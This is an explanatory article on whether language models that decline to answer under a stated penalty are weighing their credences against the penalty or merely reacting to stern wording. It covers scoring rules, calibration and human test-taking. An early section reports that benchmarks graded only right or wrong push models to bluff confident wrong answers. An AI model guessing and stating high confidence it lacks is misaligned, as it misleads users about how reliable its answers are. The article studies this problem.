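# When language models abstain under a stated penalty: using their credences or reacting to a warning

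## What is a model being asked when a wrong answer carries a stated penalty?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer factual questions fluently even when they are wrong. To reduce wrong answers, a researcher can put a scoring rule in the prompt, the text the model receives. Typically, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a set number of points. Some models then answer fewer questions. The reason is unsettled, and it matters to anyone who wants to treat a model's "I don't know" as a sign that it is uncertain.

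Suppose a model is asked what year the computer scientist Adam Kalai completed his doctorate. When the prompt sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point, the model replies "2002". When the same question is asked in a fresh conversation with a penalty of 9 points, it replies "I don't know". These conversations are invented, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT did give 2002 as the year of Kalai's thesis, which dates from 2001.

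The model may have changed its reply because it has something like a probability that 2002 is right and weighed that probability against the penalty. Suppose the probability is 70%. With 1 point at stake either way, answering gains 0.4 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead, answering loses 2 points on average, and "I don't know" is the better reply. But the model may instead have reacted to the sterner wording of a prompt with a 9-point penalty, which might make it more reluctant to answer anything at all. The change could also be due to chance, since models usually produce text by a weighted random draw and can answer the same prompt differently.

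Abstention means declining to answer a question that has a correct answer, and coverage is the share of questions the model answers. The stated penalty is the number of points the prompt says a wrong answer loses. To find out whether an abstention avoided an error, an experimenter can ask the question again and forbid "I don't know". The reply is called the forced answer. If the forced answer here is 2002, which is wrong, abstaining avoided a 9-point loss, but if it is 2001, which is correct, abstaining gave up one point.

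### Credence and its stand-ins

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The relevant credence here is the model's own probability that its answer is correct. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that philosophers normally take people's credences to be real mental states that combine with preferences to cause behaviour. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences too, but find the evidence inconclusive.

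A model's credences are calibrated when they match how often its answers are right, so about 70% of the answers it holds with a credence of 0.7 should be right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone is not enough for choosing which questions to skip. A model that gets 40% of a quiz right could attach 0.4 to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but it could not use those credences to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

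Researchers cannot measure a model's credences directly, so they usually measure token probability, stated confidence or a quantity called P(True) instead.

At each step in producing text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the token probabilities for "2002" give a figure for that answer. That figure measures the probability of the wording, so a low one need not indicate any doubt about the fact. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" express the same answer, so the probability of one fact can be spread over many phrasings. This is less of a problem when the model only has to pick a lettered option, and their largest models were well calibrated in that format. Later training can worsen calibration, though. Kalai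 and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Stated confidence is what a model writes, such as "75%", when asked how sure it is. It is easy to collect and works with commercial models whose internal numbers outsiders can't see. But the figure can change from one trial to the next, and a model could produce sensible figures by imitating how a well-calibrated person talks. The figures can also be too high. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models, none of which got more than 61% of the questions right when forced to answer. One of them, the released version of OLMo 3 7B, stated at least 90% confidence for 93% of its answers.

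To measure P(True), the experimenter shows the model a proposed answer, usually its own, asks in a second question whether it is true or false, and records the probability the model gives to "true". Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced the measure, found that it helped to separate right answers from wrong ones in models of up to 52 billion parameters. It was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them. Those models are long out of date, but it is still true that a model in this set-up cannot distinguish text it wrote from text somebody else supplied, as the paper cautions. P(True) therefore rates the written answer and may not reflect the state the model was in when it produced that answer. Moon does not treat the raw figure as a probability of being correct until it has been recalibrated on questions with known answers.

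None of these measures is the credence itself, and they can differ from one another for the same answer. If one of them doesn't match the model's behaviour, the model may have ignored its credence, or the experimenter may have measured something else. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who use stated confidence in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, acknowledge that the model's internal probability might fit its decisions to answer better than its stated confidence does. Keeling and Street argue that, even if models have credences, current techniques may generally get them wrong.

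### Why penalties are now written into prompts

Most tests of language models count only correct answers, so a guess can only help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know somebody's birthday. Guessing September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never the best reply when grading is simply right or wrong, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are correct. They also found that nine of ten influential benchmarks graded this way, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit.

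On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but that score leaves out large differences in the rest of their results.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions if each error cost 1 point | −4 | −51 |

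The last row shows OpenAI's percentages rescored with a penalty for wrong answers, though neither model had been told of one. The rescoring reverses the ranking and leaves both models below zero, the score of a model that abstains on everything.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that developers who tune models for such benchmarks end up with models that bluff, much as students do in an exam where blanks earn nothing. The point about scoring follows from arithmetic, while the claim about how benchmarks affect models is about incentives. In OpenAI's own account, evaluations do not directly cause the false answers, but they encourage developers to build models that guess.

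Their remedy is to change the grading of the existing benchmarks and to state the new rule with each question. The suggested instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident, since mistakes are penalized", and then sets out the points: a loss of t/(1−t) for a mistake, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". The formula makes t the break-even probability, the chance of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 with a penalty of 9. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where its own formula gives 3.)

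Marking down wrong answers is an old idea. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have penalized them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, with the rule stated in the instructions. Researchers studying false answers from language models have also long used penalties, but mostly without telling the model. Wu and colleagues put explicit penalties into prompts earlier in 2025, which Kalai and colleagues call a notable exception.

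Kalai and colleagues argue for disclosing the penalty partly on grounds of fairness, since students would object to an unspecified penalty and developers would struggle to agree on the right one. The stronger reason is that a cautious model scores better if a hidden penalty is high and a bold one scores better if it is low, so no fallible model is best in general. Once the threshold is in the prompt, a single model can in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting how much it answers. They call this behavioural calibration. It is attractive because an outsider can check it from accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

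That proposal assumes that the model treats abstention as an available reply, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the number in the prompt. An instruction can tell the model that it may abstain and state the number, but it cannot provide the estimate or make the model use it.

### Four leading models under the stated rule

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, is a later version of the 2025 preprint by the same four researchers. It words the rule differently. As Moon reproduces it, the instruction at a threshold of 0.75 is "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", and another sentence gives an abstention 75% of the credit for a correct answer. A wrong answer earns nothing.

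The two wordings are interchangeable for a model that works out expected scores. Subtracting 0.75 from each score in the newer version and multiplying by 4 gives the older scale at the same threshold, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a mistake. But a model that reacts to vocabulary may respond to them quite differently, because the older version is worded in terms of penalties for mistakes and the newer one in terms of credit for abstaining.

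The *Nature* paper includes a case study of four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. All four also scored below a policy of never answering anything, both at 0.75 and at 0.9. Moon gives their average points per question on the penalty scale:

| Model | Threshold 0.75 (a mistake costs 3) | Threshold 0.9 (a mistake costs 9) |
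|---|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

A negative score means that the answers a model gave were right less often than the threshold required. Gemini 3 Pro came close to breaking even at a threshold of 0.75, but no model did at 0.9. The models abstained more, but not nearly enough to break even. At that threshold, a model that answered every question and scored between −1.01 and −1.50 would be right 75% to 80% of the time. The more questions a model declines, the less accurate it must be on the rest to get the same score.

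Losing points does not show that the models ignored their credences. A model can apply the rule faithfully and still lose points if its credences are too high. If it assigns 0.95 to answers that are right 70% of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.9 when it should abstain. A model that has accurate credences but doesn't use them to decide whether to answer could end up with the same score. The rise in abstention does not show that the models used their credences either, because a demand for 90% certainty is also a stronger warning than a demand for 75%.

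### What the extra silence could mean

In an invented example, a model faces 100 questions. At a penalty of 1, it answers 80, 60 correctly and 20 wrongly. At a penalty of 9, it answers only 40. Abstention has risen from 20% to 60%, but reporting only this increase leaves out most of what a user needs to know.

If the model dropped the answers it was least confident in, and its credences are any good, the remaining 40 might contain 38 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. It would then score 20 points, with an error rate of 5% among the answers given. If the wording merely made the model reluctant, and it dropped answers regardless of their quality, coverage would be the same, but the remaining 40 would contain about 30 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. It would then score −60, and its error rate would still be 25%, as it was before the penalty went up.

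Suppose someone uses a model to check drug doses. If the model abstains based on its credences, "I don't know" tells the user that its confidence fell short of the stated standard, and the user can set that standard according to the harm an error would do. If the model is instead reacting to the warning, "I don't know" reflects the tone of the prompt. The withheld answers may be as good as those the model gave, and rewording the prompt without changing any numbers might bring them back.

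Real models could also fall between the two. A warning might make a model withhold its lowest-confidence answers first, yet the model might respond the same way to a penalty of 2 as to a penalty of 9. Such a model would make fewer errors with the warning than without it, but changing the size of the penalty would not control its error rate. Another model could answer less often as the penalty grows but withhold answers other than its lowest-confidence ones. Which answers a model withholds and whether it withholds more as the penalty grows therefore need to be measured separately.

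## How would a model with fixed credences behave, and how would one that only hears a warning?

A single "I don't know" fits either account. Decisions over many questions and several penalties can distinguish them, because a model that compares its credences with the penalty should stop giving each answer at a penalty that depends on its credence in that answer. The simplest such model has one credence for each answer, keeps it whatever penalty the prompt states, and answers whenever answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. Real models may differ from this one in several ways, but its predictions are specific enough to test.

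### The break-even probability

Let p be the model's credence that its answer is correct, and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when p(1 + L) is greater than L, and the break-even probability is

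L / (1 + L).

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give break-even probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With no penalty the break-even probability is 0, so under ordinary grading a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

The break-even probability rises more slowly as the penalty grows. Increasing the penalty from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.5, while increasing the penalty from 9 to 99 raises it by only 0.09. Wang and colleagues used penalties from 0.1 to 100, which correspond to break-even probabilities from 0.09 to 0.99. A model that follows the rule would not necessarily abstain three times as often when the penalty triples.

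Some scoring rules also give credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns g points, answering has to beat g instead of 0, and the break-even probability becomes

(g + L) / (1 + L).

Several scoring rules can therefore set the same break-even probability. It is 0.75 if a mistake loses 3 points and abstaining earns nothing, if a mistake loses nothing and abstaining earns 0.75 points, or if a mistake loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.5. Kalai and colleagues rely on this equivalence in their *Nature* paper, which states the rule as credit for abstaining.

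A correct answer need not be worth 1 point either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) gives the threshold for any three scores as the score for abstaining minus the score for a wrong answer, divided by the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one. Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the threshold unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rescaled rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and abstaining scores 0. Dividing these scores by 0.15 gives the familiar rule, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of about 5.7 for a mistake.

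C. K. Chow set out this rule in 1970 for pattern recognition, where a machine assigns each case to one of several classes. The machine finds the most probable class and rejects the case, meaning it declines to classify it, if that class's probability is below a threshold. As Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) explain in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, the probability of the chosen class is the probability that the classification is right, so the threshold removes the classifications most likely to be wrong first. Chow proved that this gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections, provided the machine has the exact probabilities.

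*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) applies Chow's rule to quantum measurement and gives the threshold as 1 minus the loss from rejecting divided by the loss from an error. Under a stated penalty of L, abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a mistake scores 1 + L points less, so the threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + L), which is again L/(1 + L).

### Ten questions at three penalties

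Suppose a model faces ten questions, and its credences in its answers are 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose also that these credences are calibrated. If the model follows the rule, its average results are as follows:

| Penalty | Break-even probability | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.28 | 3.72 | 6.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 7 | 5.38 | 1.62 | 3.76 |
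| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.53 | 0.47 | 2.12 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The score falls as the penalty rises, but it would fall much further if the model kept answering the same seven questions, from an average of 0.52 points at a penalty of 3 to −9.20 at a penalty of 9.

When the penalty rises from 1 to 3, the model drops the answers with credences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, which have a mean of 0.62. If it dropped three of its seven answers at random instead, the mean credence of the dropped answers would average 0.77, the same as the mean of all seven.

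Some wrong decisions lose far more points than others. Wang and colleagues derive that the expected loss from making the wrong choice is (1 + L) times the distance between the credence and the break-even probability, where L is the penalty. Answering with a credence of 0.70 loses an expected 0.2 points at a penalty of 3, where the break-even probability is 0.75, and 2 points at a penalty of 9, where it is 0.90.

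### What fixed credences predict

The most basic prediction is that the model won't answer a question at a high penalty if it declined that question at a lower one. A credence below 0.5 is also below 0.75. Moon uses this to test whether a model could be following the stated rule with beliefs that don't depend on the threshold. The prediction implies that coverage can't rise with the penalty, but checking coverage alone is a weaker test than comparing the model's decisions question by question. Coverage would fall as predicted if a model answered seven questions at a penalty of 1 and four at a penalty of 3, even if one of those four was a question it had declined at the lower penalty.

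A model that uses fixed credences can keep the same coverage when the penalty rises. Raising the penalty from 9 to 10 moves the break-even probability from 0.90 to about 0.91, and none of the ten credences lies in between, so the model should still answer two questions. If a model knows some answers thoroughly and the rest not at all, its coverage might not change over a wide range of penalties. To interpret unchanged coverage, an experimenter needs evidence that some of the model's credences lie between the break-even probabilities for the lowest and highest penalties tested.

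If the credences are calibrated, a second prediction is that the accuracy of the newly dropped answers should lie between the two break-even probabilities. An answer that the model gives at a penalty of 1 and withholds at a penalty of 3 must have a credence between 0.5 and 0.75. The three newly dropped answers in the example have an average credence of 0.62, inside that range, while three random ones average 0.77, just above it. When the penalty rises from 3 to 9, the model drops the answers with credences of 0.85 and 0.80, whose mean of 0.825 lies between 0.75 and 0.9.

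This follows from a result of Chow's that Combes and Ferrie restate. When the penalty for a mistake is 1, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the penalty for rejecting a case. On this scale, a penalty of 3 for wrong answers is equivalent to a penalty of 1/4 for rejecting, so an answer exactly at the threshold has a one in four chance of being wrong. The result also implies that later abstentions avoid fewer errors than earlier ones. In the example, the model's first three abstentions avoid an average of 0.70 errors each, the next three avoid 0.38 each, and the two added as the penalty rises from 3 to 9 avoid less than 0.18 each.

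Accuracy within the predicted range is limited evidence that a model follows the rule, because dropping answers at random can produce it too. If a model correctly cut its answers to four and then dropped two of them at random, the dropped answers would have an accuracy of 0.88 on average, which is also between 0.75 and 0.9. Comparing the accuracy of the newly dropped answers with that of the answers the model still gives helps separate the two cases. Under the rule, these averages are 0.825 and 0.94, while under random dropping they are the same. Both checks need many more than ten questions. Even with 100 newly dropped answers, an observed accuracy of 62% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

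The formulas also predict that the model makes the same choices whenever the break-even probability is the same. If a correct answer earns 10 points and a mistake loses 30, the model should still answer four of the ten questions, as it does when the scores are 1 and −3. A model that reacts to the size of the printed penalty might answer fewer questions when the penalty is 30 than when it is 3.

None of these predictions requires the model to have an exact credence. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying Chow's rule requires knowing only whether a probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. One decision therefore reveals little about a credence, but decisions at several penalties narrow it down. If a model following the rule answers at a penalty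 of 1 and abstains at a penalty of 3, its credence is between 0.5 and 0.75.

### Risk aversion, miscalibration, noise and shifting credences

The predictions rest on assumptions that a real model may violate while still using its credences. A failed prediction therefore counts against the assumptions as a set, and what it means depends on which of them is wrong.

A risk-averse model gives losses more weight than their point values. Suppose it counts every lost point double, so that a penalty of L counts as 2L. Its break-even probabilities are then 0.67, 0.86 and 0.95 at penalties of 1, 3 and 9, and it answers five, two and one of the ten questions. It still never answers a question that it declined at a lower penalty. This holds for any attitude to risk, provided that the model treats a larger loss as worse than a smaller one and its attitude to risk stays the same between prompts.

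The prediction about accuracy fails for the risk-averse model. When the penalty rises from 1 to 3, the model drops the answers with credences of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. Their mean is 0.78, which is above 0.75, the break-even probability calculated from the stated points at a penalty of 3. The three credences lie between the model's own break-even probabilities for the two penalties, but an experimenter working from the stated points would not know those probabilities.

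Risk aversion can also make a model behave differently under equivalent scoring rules. Under the rule that gives 0.75 for abstaining and nothing for a mistake, no points are lost, so doubling the weight of losses leaves the break-even probability at 0.75. Under the rule that takes away 3 points for a mistake, doubling that weight raises the break-even probability to 0.86. With the same credences, the model would answer four of the ten questions under the first rule and two under the second. If a model abstains more when a prompt mentions penalties than when it offers an equivalent reward, the word "penalty" may have acted as a warning, but the model may also weigh losses more heavily than gains.

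Miscalibration, however severe, does not change the pattern across penalties. The model still requires a higher credence to answer as the penalty rises, so it never answers a question at a high penalty that it declined at a low one. But the dropped answers can be less accurate than predicted. If all ten credences are 0.15 too high, the three answers dropped between penalties of 1 and 3 are right only 47% of the time, which is below the predicted range. They are still less accurate than the four answers the model keeps, because the equal shift leaves the order unchanged.

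Uneven miscalibration does more damage. Suppose the answers with credences of 0.85 and 0.80 are about dates, where the model is overconfident and right only half the time. The answers with credences of 0.70 and 0.60 are about capital cities, where it is underconfident and right 95% of the time. At a penalty of 3, the model keeps the dates and drops the capitals. If its other credences are accurate, the three answers it drops are right 82% of the time and the four it keeps only 72%, even though it has followed the rule exactly.

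Fumera and colleagues show that no single threshold can correct errors of this kind. If a classifier overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of another, it accepts cases it should reject and rejects cases it should accept. They propose a separate threshold for each class, which gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold at every rejection rate in their tests on remote-sensing images of English farmland. Similarly, a language model that chooses badly which questions to answer may still have used its credences, because the credences themselves may have been poor.

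The prediction that a declined question stays declined as the penalty rises holds strictly only if the model makes no random errors. Suppose the model follows the rule but does the opposite on a random tenth of its decisions. When the penalty rises from 1 to 3, it has a 9% chance of declining and then answering any question that it should answer both times or decline both times. For the three questions on which its choice should change, the chance is 1%. Altogether, about 7% of questions would show this reversal, which would never happen with fixed credences and error-free decisions.

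Noise affects the averages less. Mean coverage in the noisy version still falls, from 6.6 questions at a penalty of 1 to 4.2 at 3 and 2.6 at 9. The answers dropped between penalties of 1 and 3 still have a mean credence of 0.62, because slips on strong and weak answers happen to cancel out, which they won't always do. A few reversals are therefore weak evidence against the use of credences, and their number needs to be compared with how often the model switches between answering and abstaining when the penalty stays the same. Always taking the most probable next token, as Moon did, removes the random draw but not the instability that a small change in the prompt can cause.

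The hardest case to interpret is one in which the stated penalty changes the credences themselves. If stern wording makes a model doubt all its answers, coverage still falls as the penalty rises, but faster than with fixed credences. Suppose penalties of 3 and 9 each lower every credence by 0.12. The model then answers two questions at a penalty of 3 and none at a penalty of 9. The two answers it drops between those penalties are right 94% of the time, well above the 75% to 90% predicted for fixed credences. The model still applies its credences to the penalty, but the warning has distorted them first, so both accounts are partly right.

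A higher penalty could also raise a model's credences. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering might check its work more carefully when a mistake loses 9 points. If that raises its credence in one answer from 0.70 to 0.95, it will decline the question at a penalty of 3 and answer it at a penalty of 9. This violates the prediction for fixed credences, even though each decision is correct given the model's credence at the time. Moon acknowledges that a test of decisions alone cannot exclude such shifts. An experimenter can look for them by measuring the model's confidence at each penalty. Wang and colleagues did this with stated confidence, which barely changed.

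### Other reasons to abstain more

A warning could make a model reluctant to answer any question, however likely its answer is to be right. This is indiscriminate hedging. If such a model starts with the same seven answers and drops three at random, the remaining four are still right 77% of the time. At a penalty of 3, it scores 0.30 points on average, while the model that follows the rule scores 2.12. At a penalty of 9, with two answers left, it scores −2.63 and the rule-following model scores 0.80.

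A model that abstains indiscriminately might still do so more often when the penalty for a mistake is 9 points than when it is 3, and its coverage could match the rule exactly at both penalties. A graph of coverage against the penalty would not distinguish it from a model that uses fixed credences, but the dropped answers would, because they would be no worse than those it kept. Reversals would also be common if the model abstained on different questions each time the experimenter changed the prompt.

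Selectivity (how much more often a model abstains where its forced answer is wrong than where it is right) would therefore reveal indiscriminate hedging. But a selective model need not be using the size of the penalty, because a warning might raise the confidence it requires before answering by an amount unrelated to the stated number.

Suppose that the model normally answers whenever its credence is above 0.5, and that any mention of a penalty raises this threshold to 0.75. Without a warning, it answers seven of the ten questions. With one, it drops the answers with credences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, the same three that the rule-following model drops when the penalty rises from 1 to 3. The two models are equally selective over this step, but the warned model would have dropped the same three answers whatever penalty the warning stated.

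The match extends beyond this example. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares three aims: minimizing the total cost of errors and rejections, answering as much as possible within a limit on the error rate, and making as few errors as possible while answering a given share of cases. It proves that the best strategy for all three is to accept cases whose risk of error is below some threshold and reject those above it. A score that only ranks cases correctly by risk is enough to build this strategy. Lowering the threshold removes the riskiest remaining answers first, however the threshold was set. If a model drops the answers least likely to be correct, that is evidence that it has some information about which answers those are, but not that it compared this information with the penalty.

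Varying the penalty exposes the warned model, because it answers four questions whether a mistake loses 1, 3 or 9 points. At a penalty of 1, this is too few, and it scores 3.06 points, compared with 3.76 under the rule. At a penalty of 9, it is too many, and the model scores −0.70, compared with 0.80 under the rule. At a penalty of 3, the model matches the rule's score because its fixed threshold happens to be correct for that penalty. A test at only one penalty could therefore make a fixed habit of caution look like a correct calculation.

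The offer to abstain could itself increase abstention. Prompts that state a penalty usually mention "I don't know" as an acceptable reply, while prompts without one often don't. A model that rarely uses the phrase unprompted may use it often once the prompt includes it. Moon varied the offer and the threshold separately and found that a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" had far more effect than the threshold's value. If only the offer matters, abstention should rise just as much when the prompt makes the offer without stating a penalty, and it should stay level as a stated penalty grows.

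A model that uses its credences could also show such a jump, because it may need to learn from the prompt that abstaining is allowed before it can apply a threshold. If the model is only reacting to the offer to abstain, it might abstain at random or mainly on questions for which it has no ready answer. Adding a penalty to a prompt that had none introduces the offer together with the rest of the scoring rule, so comparing two penalties in otherwise identical prompts is more informative.

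Finally, the model might abstain based on how hard the question looks, without estimating whether its own answer would be right. It could decline questions about obscure villages and minor officials and answer those about capitals and famous films. Moon calls this sort of pattern a difficulty prior. Obscure questions do tend to produce more errors, so a model could be fairly selective this way. It could also respond to a higher penalty by declining questions that look moderately hard.

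In the ten-question example, suppose the answer with a credence of 0.92 is about an obscure village that the model happens to know well, and the one at 0.60 is about a famous film it is unsure of. When the penalty rises from 1 to 3, a model that judges questions by how hard they look might drop the village and the answers at 0.70 and 0.55, but keep the film. Its newly dropped answers have a mean credence of 0.72, inside the range that fixed credences predict, and those it keeps average 0.80. Coverage falls from seven to four, also as predicted. The model passes every check so far, although it scores only 0.84 points where the rule would score 2.12. To detect the difference, an experimenter needs hard-looking questions that the model can answer and easy-looking ones that it can't.

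### Selectivity and response to size

Most of these accounts can be sorted by selectivity and by response to size, the change in abstention when only the number in the stated penalty or threshold changes. Together they give four possible results:

| | Abstention rises with the stated penalty | Abstention stays the same at every penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains more often where its answer would be wrong | Penalty-sensitive selection: the pattern expected if the model compares informative credences with the penalty. Judging how hard questions look can also produce it. | General caution: the model has some information about which answers are likely to be wrong, but its bar does not depend on the number. |
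| Abstains equally often where its answer would be right or wrong | Scaled hedging: a higher penalty buys more silence, but the remaining answers are no more accurate. | Blanket hedging: the model gives up right and wrong answers alike, and by the same amount at every penalty. |

Each cell in the table describes a behaviour, which can have more than one cause. A model that follows the rule will look generally cautious over penalties from 1 to 9 if its credences all lie above 0.9 or below 0.5. Its behaviour will look like scaled hedging if its credences carry no information about which answers are right. Both cases require a separate measure of the model's confidence. A model that never abstains doesn't fit in the table, because it has dropped no answers to examine.

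A model can drop its least likely answers first, and drop more as the penalty rises, but still set its bar for answering in the wrong place. For example, a model with calibrated credences might raise its bar from 0.50 to 0.58 to 0.65 as the penalty rises from 1 to 3 to 9. It would then answer seven, six and five of the ten questions, and at a penalty of 9 it would lose 2.70 points on average. The answer it drops between penalties of 3 and 9 has a 60% chance of being right, whereas the rule would drop answers with a 75% to 90% chance at that step. An overconfident model that applied the correct bar could make the same choices.

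## How can we measure whether the dropped answers would have been wrong?

An abstention leaves no answer to grade, so an experimenter needs a forced answer to find out whether abstaining avoided an error. Psychologists had the same problem with people decades before it arose with language models, and they found workarounds that carry over fairly well.

### People choosing which answers to give

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) studied how people, such as court witnesses, decide what to report from memory. In their account, which resembles Chow's rule, a person retrieves the best answer available, judges how likely it is to be right, and volunteers it if that probability passes a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

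In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice. Some students had to produce the answers, and others chose from five options. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the probability that each answer was right. The second time, they could skip questions. A right answer now won 1 shekel, while a wrong one lost 1 shekel for some students and 10 shekels for the rest. The break-even probabilities were therefore 0.50 and 0.91.

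Volunteering followed confidence closely. Students' mean confidence was 89% in the answers they volunteered and 29% in those they withheld. Koriat and Goldsmith computed gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The gamma between confidence and volunteering averaged 0.97 for students who produced their own answers and 0.93 for those who chose from options. The gamma between confidence and being right was lower, at 0.87 and 0.68, so the students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified.

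The researchers then looked for the confidence threshold that best reproduced each student's decisions to volunteer or withhold answers. A single threshold per student accounted for 92% of the decisions. The thresholds averaged 0.61 when a mistake cost 1 shekel and 0.84 when it cost 10. Students were right to raise their thresholds for the larger penalty, but they didn't adjust enough, and were a little too cautious at the low penalty and too bold at the high one. Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay a net loss, which may explain some of the boldness, since a student already below zero had nothing more to lose.

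The second experiment tested what happens when confidence is a poor guide to being right. It mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The gamma between confidence and being right was 0.90 on the ordinary questions but only 0.26 on the deceptive ones. On the deceptive questions, the gamma between confidence and volunteering an answer was still 0.88, and the students' thresholds were about the same for both kinds of question. The students were therefore using their confidence much as before, even though it was misleading.

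An experimenter who had only the forced answers, without the confidence ratings, might have mistakenly concluded that the students were skipping the deceptive questions at random, because the withheld answers were not much worse than random skipping would produce. Low selectivity in a language model is just as ambiguous without a separate measure of confidence.

Each student faced only one payoff, so the first experiment cannot show whether anyone would have declined a question at the low penalty but answered it at the high one. This is easier to test with language models because an experimenter can ask a model the same question at every penalty, each time in a new conversation that includes nothing from the others.

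### Exams that deduct points for errors

Exam researchers have collected similar data on a larger scale. Many multiple-choice tests have used formula scoring, in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 1/(C − 1) points, where C is the number of options (Frary, 1988, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*). With five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, so the break-even probability is 0.2, the same as the chance that a blind guess is right. *To Guess or Not to Guess* points out that a student who wants the highest expected score therefore never gains by leaving a question blank.

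The psychometrician Frederic Lord offered a justification for formula scoring in 1975. According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, it requires that examinees omit only the questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. If so, their answers to the omitted questions should be right only as often as chance predicts. Frary reports that a number of studies had examinees go back and answer the questions they had omitted, and that these answers were right more often than chance would predict, so the examinees had some knowledge of what they had left blank.

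The loss can be considerable. *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) describes earlier classroom data in which psychology students omitted 25% of exam questions when omitting 10% would have given them the best scores. The students did no better by the third exam. But they received a small bonus for any right answer they held back, which may have encouraged them to hold back more.

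Attitudes to risk can produce such results even when students don't underestimate what they know. Suppose a student can rule out one of five options and so has a 25% chance of being right. Answering gains 0.0625 points on average. But if the student counts every lost point double, the break-even probability rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The student then leaves such questions blank, despite knowing the odds, and so omits answers that would be right more often than chance.

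Such a student, like the risk-averse model described earlier, may also respond differently to a penalty for wrong answers and an equivalent reward for omissions, as *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows. In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, participants stated how certain they would need to be before answering questions on hypothetical tests, and the framing of the rule affected how willing they were to guess. Frary adds a simpler explanation, which surveys support, that some examinees wrongly believe random guessing is likely to lower their score.

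Misinformation would instead make omitted answers right less often than chance, because a student who has mistakenly ruled out the right option will be wrong whichever of the others they pick. A single average over all the blanks can mix timid students with misinformed ones.

Open-ended questions have no chance level, so the natural comparison is with the break-even probability. If the withheld answers are right more often than that, the model has been too cautious for the stated points. Its credences may be too low, it may weigh losses heavily, or it may have misread the rule. The forced answers will look the same in each case.

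### Making a model guess after it abstains

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models in two stages. In the first, the model may answer or say "I don't know". If it abstains, the second stage requires it to give its best guess. The researchers can then grade an answer to every question, including those on which the model first abstained.

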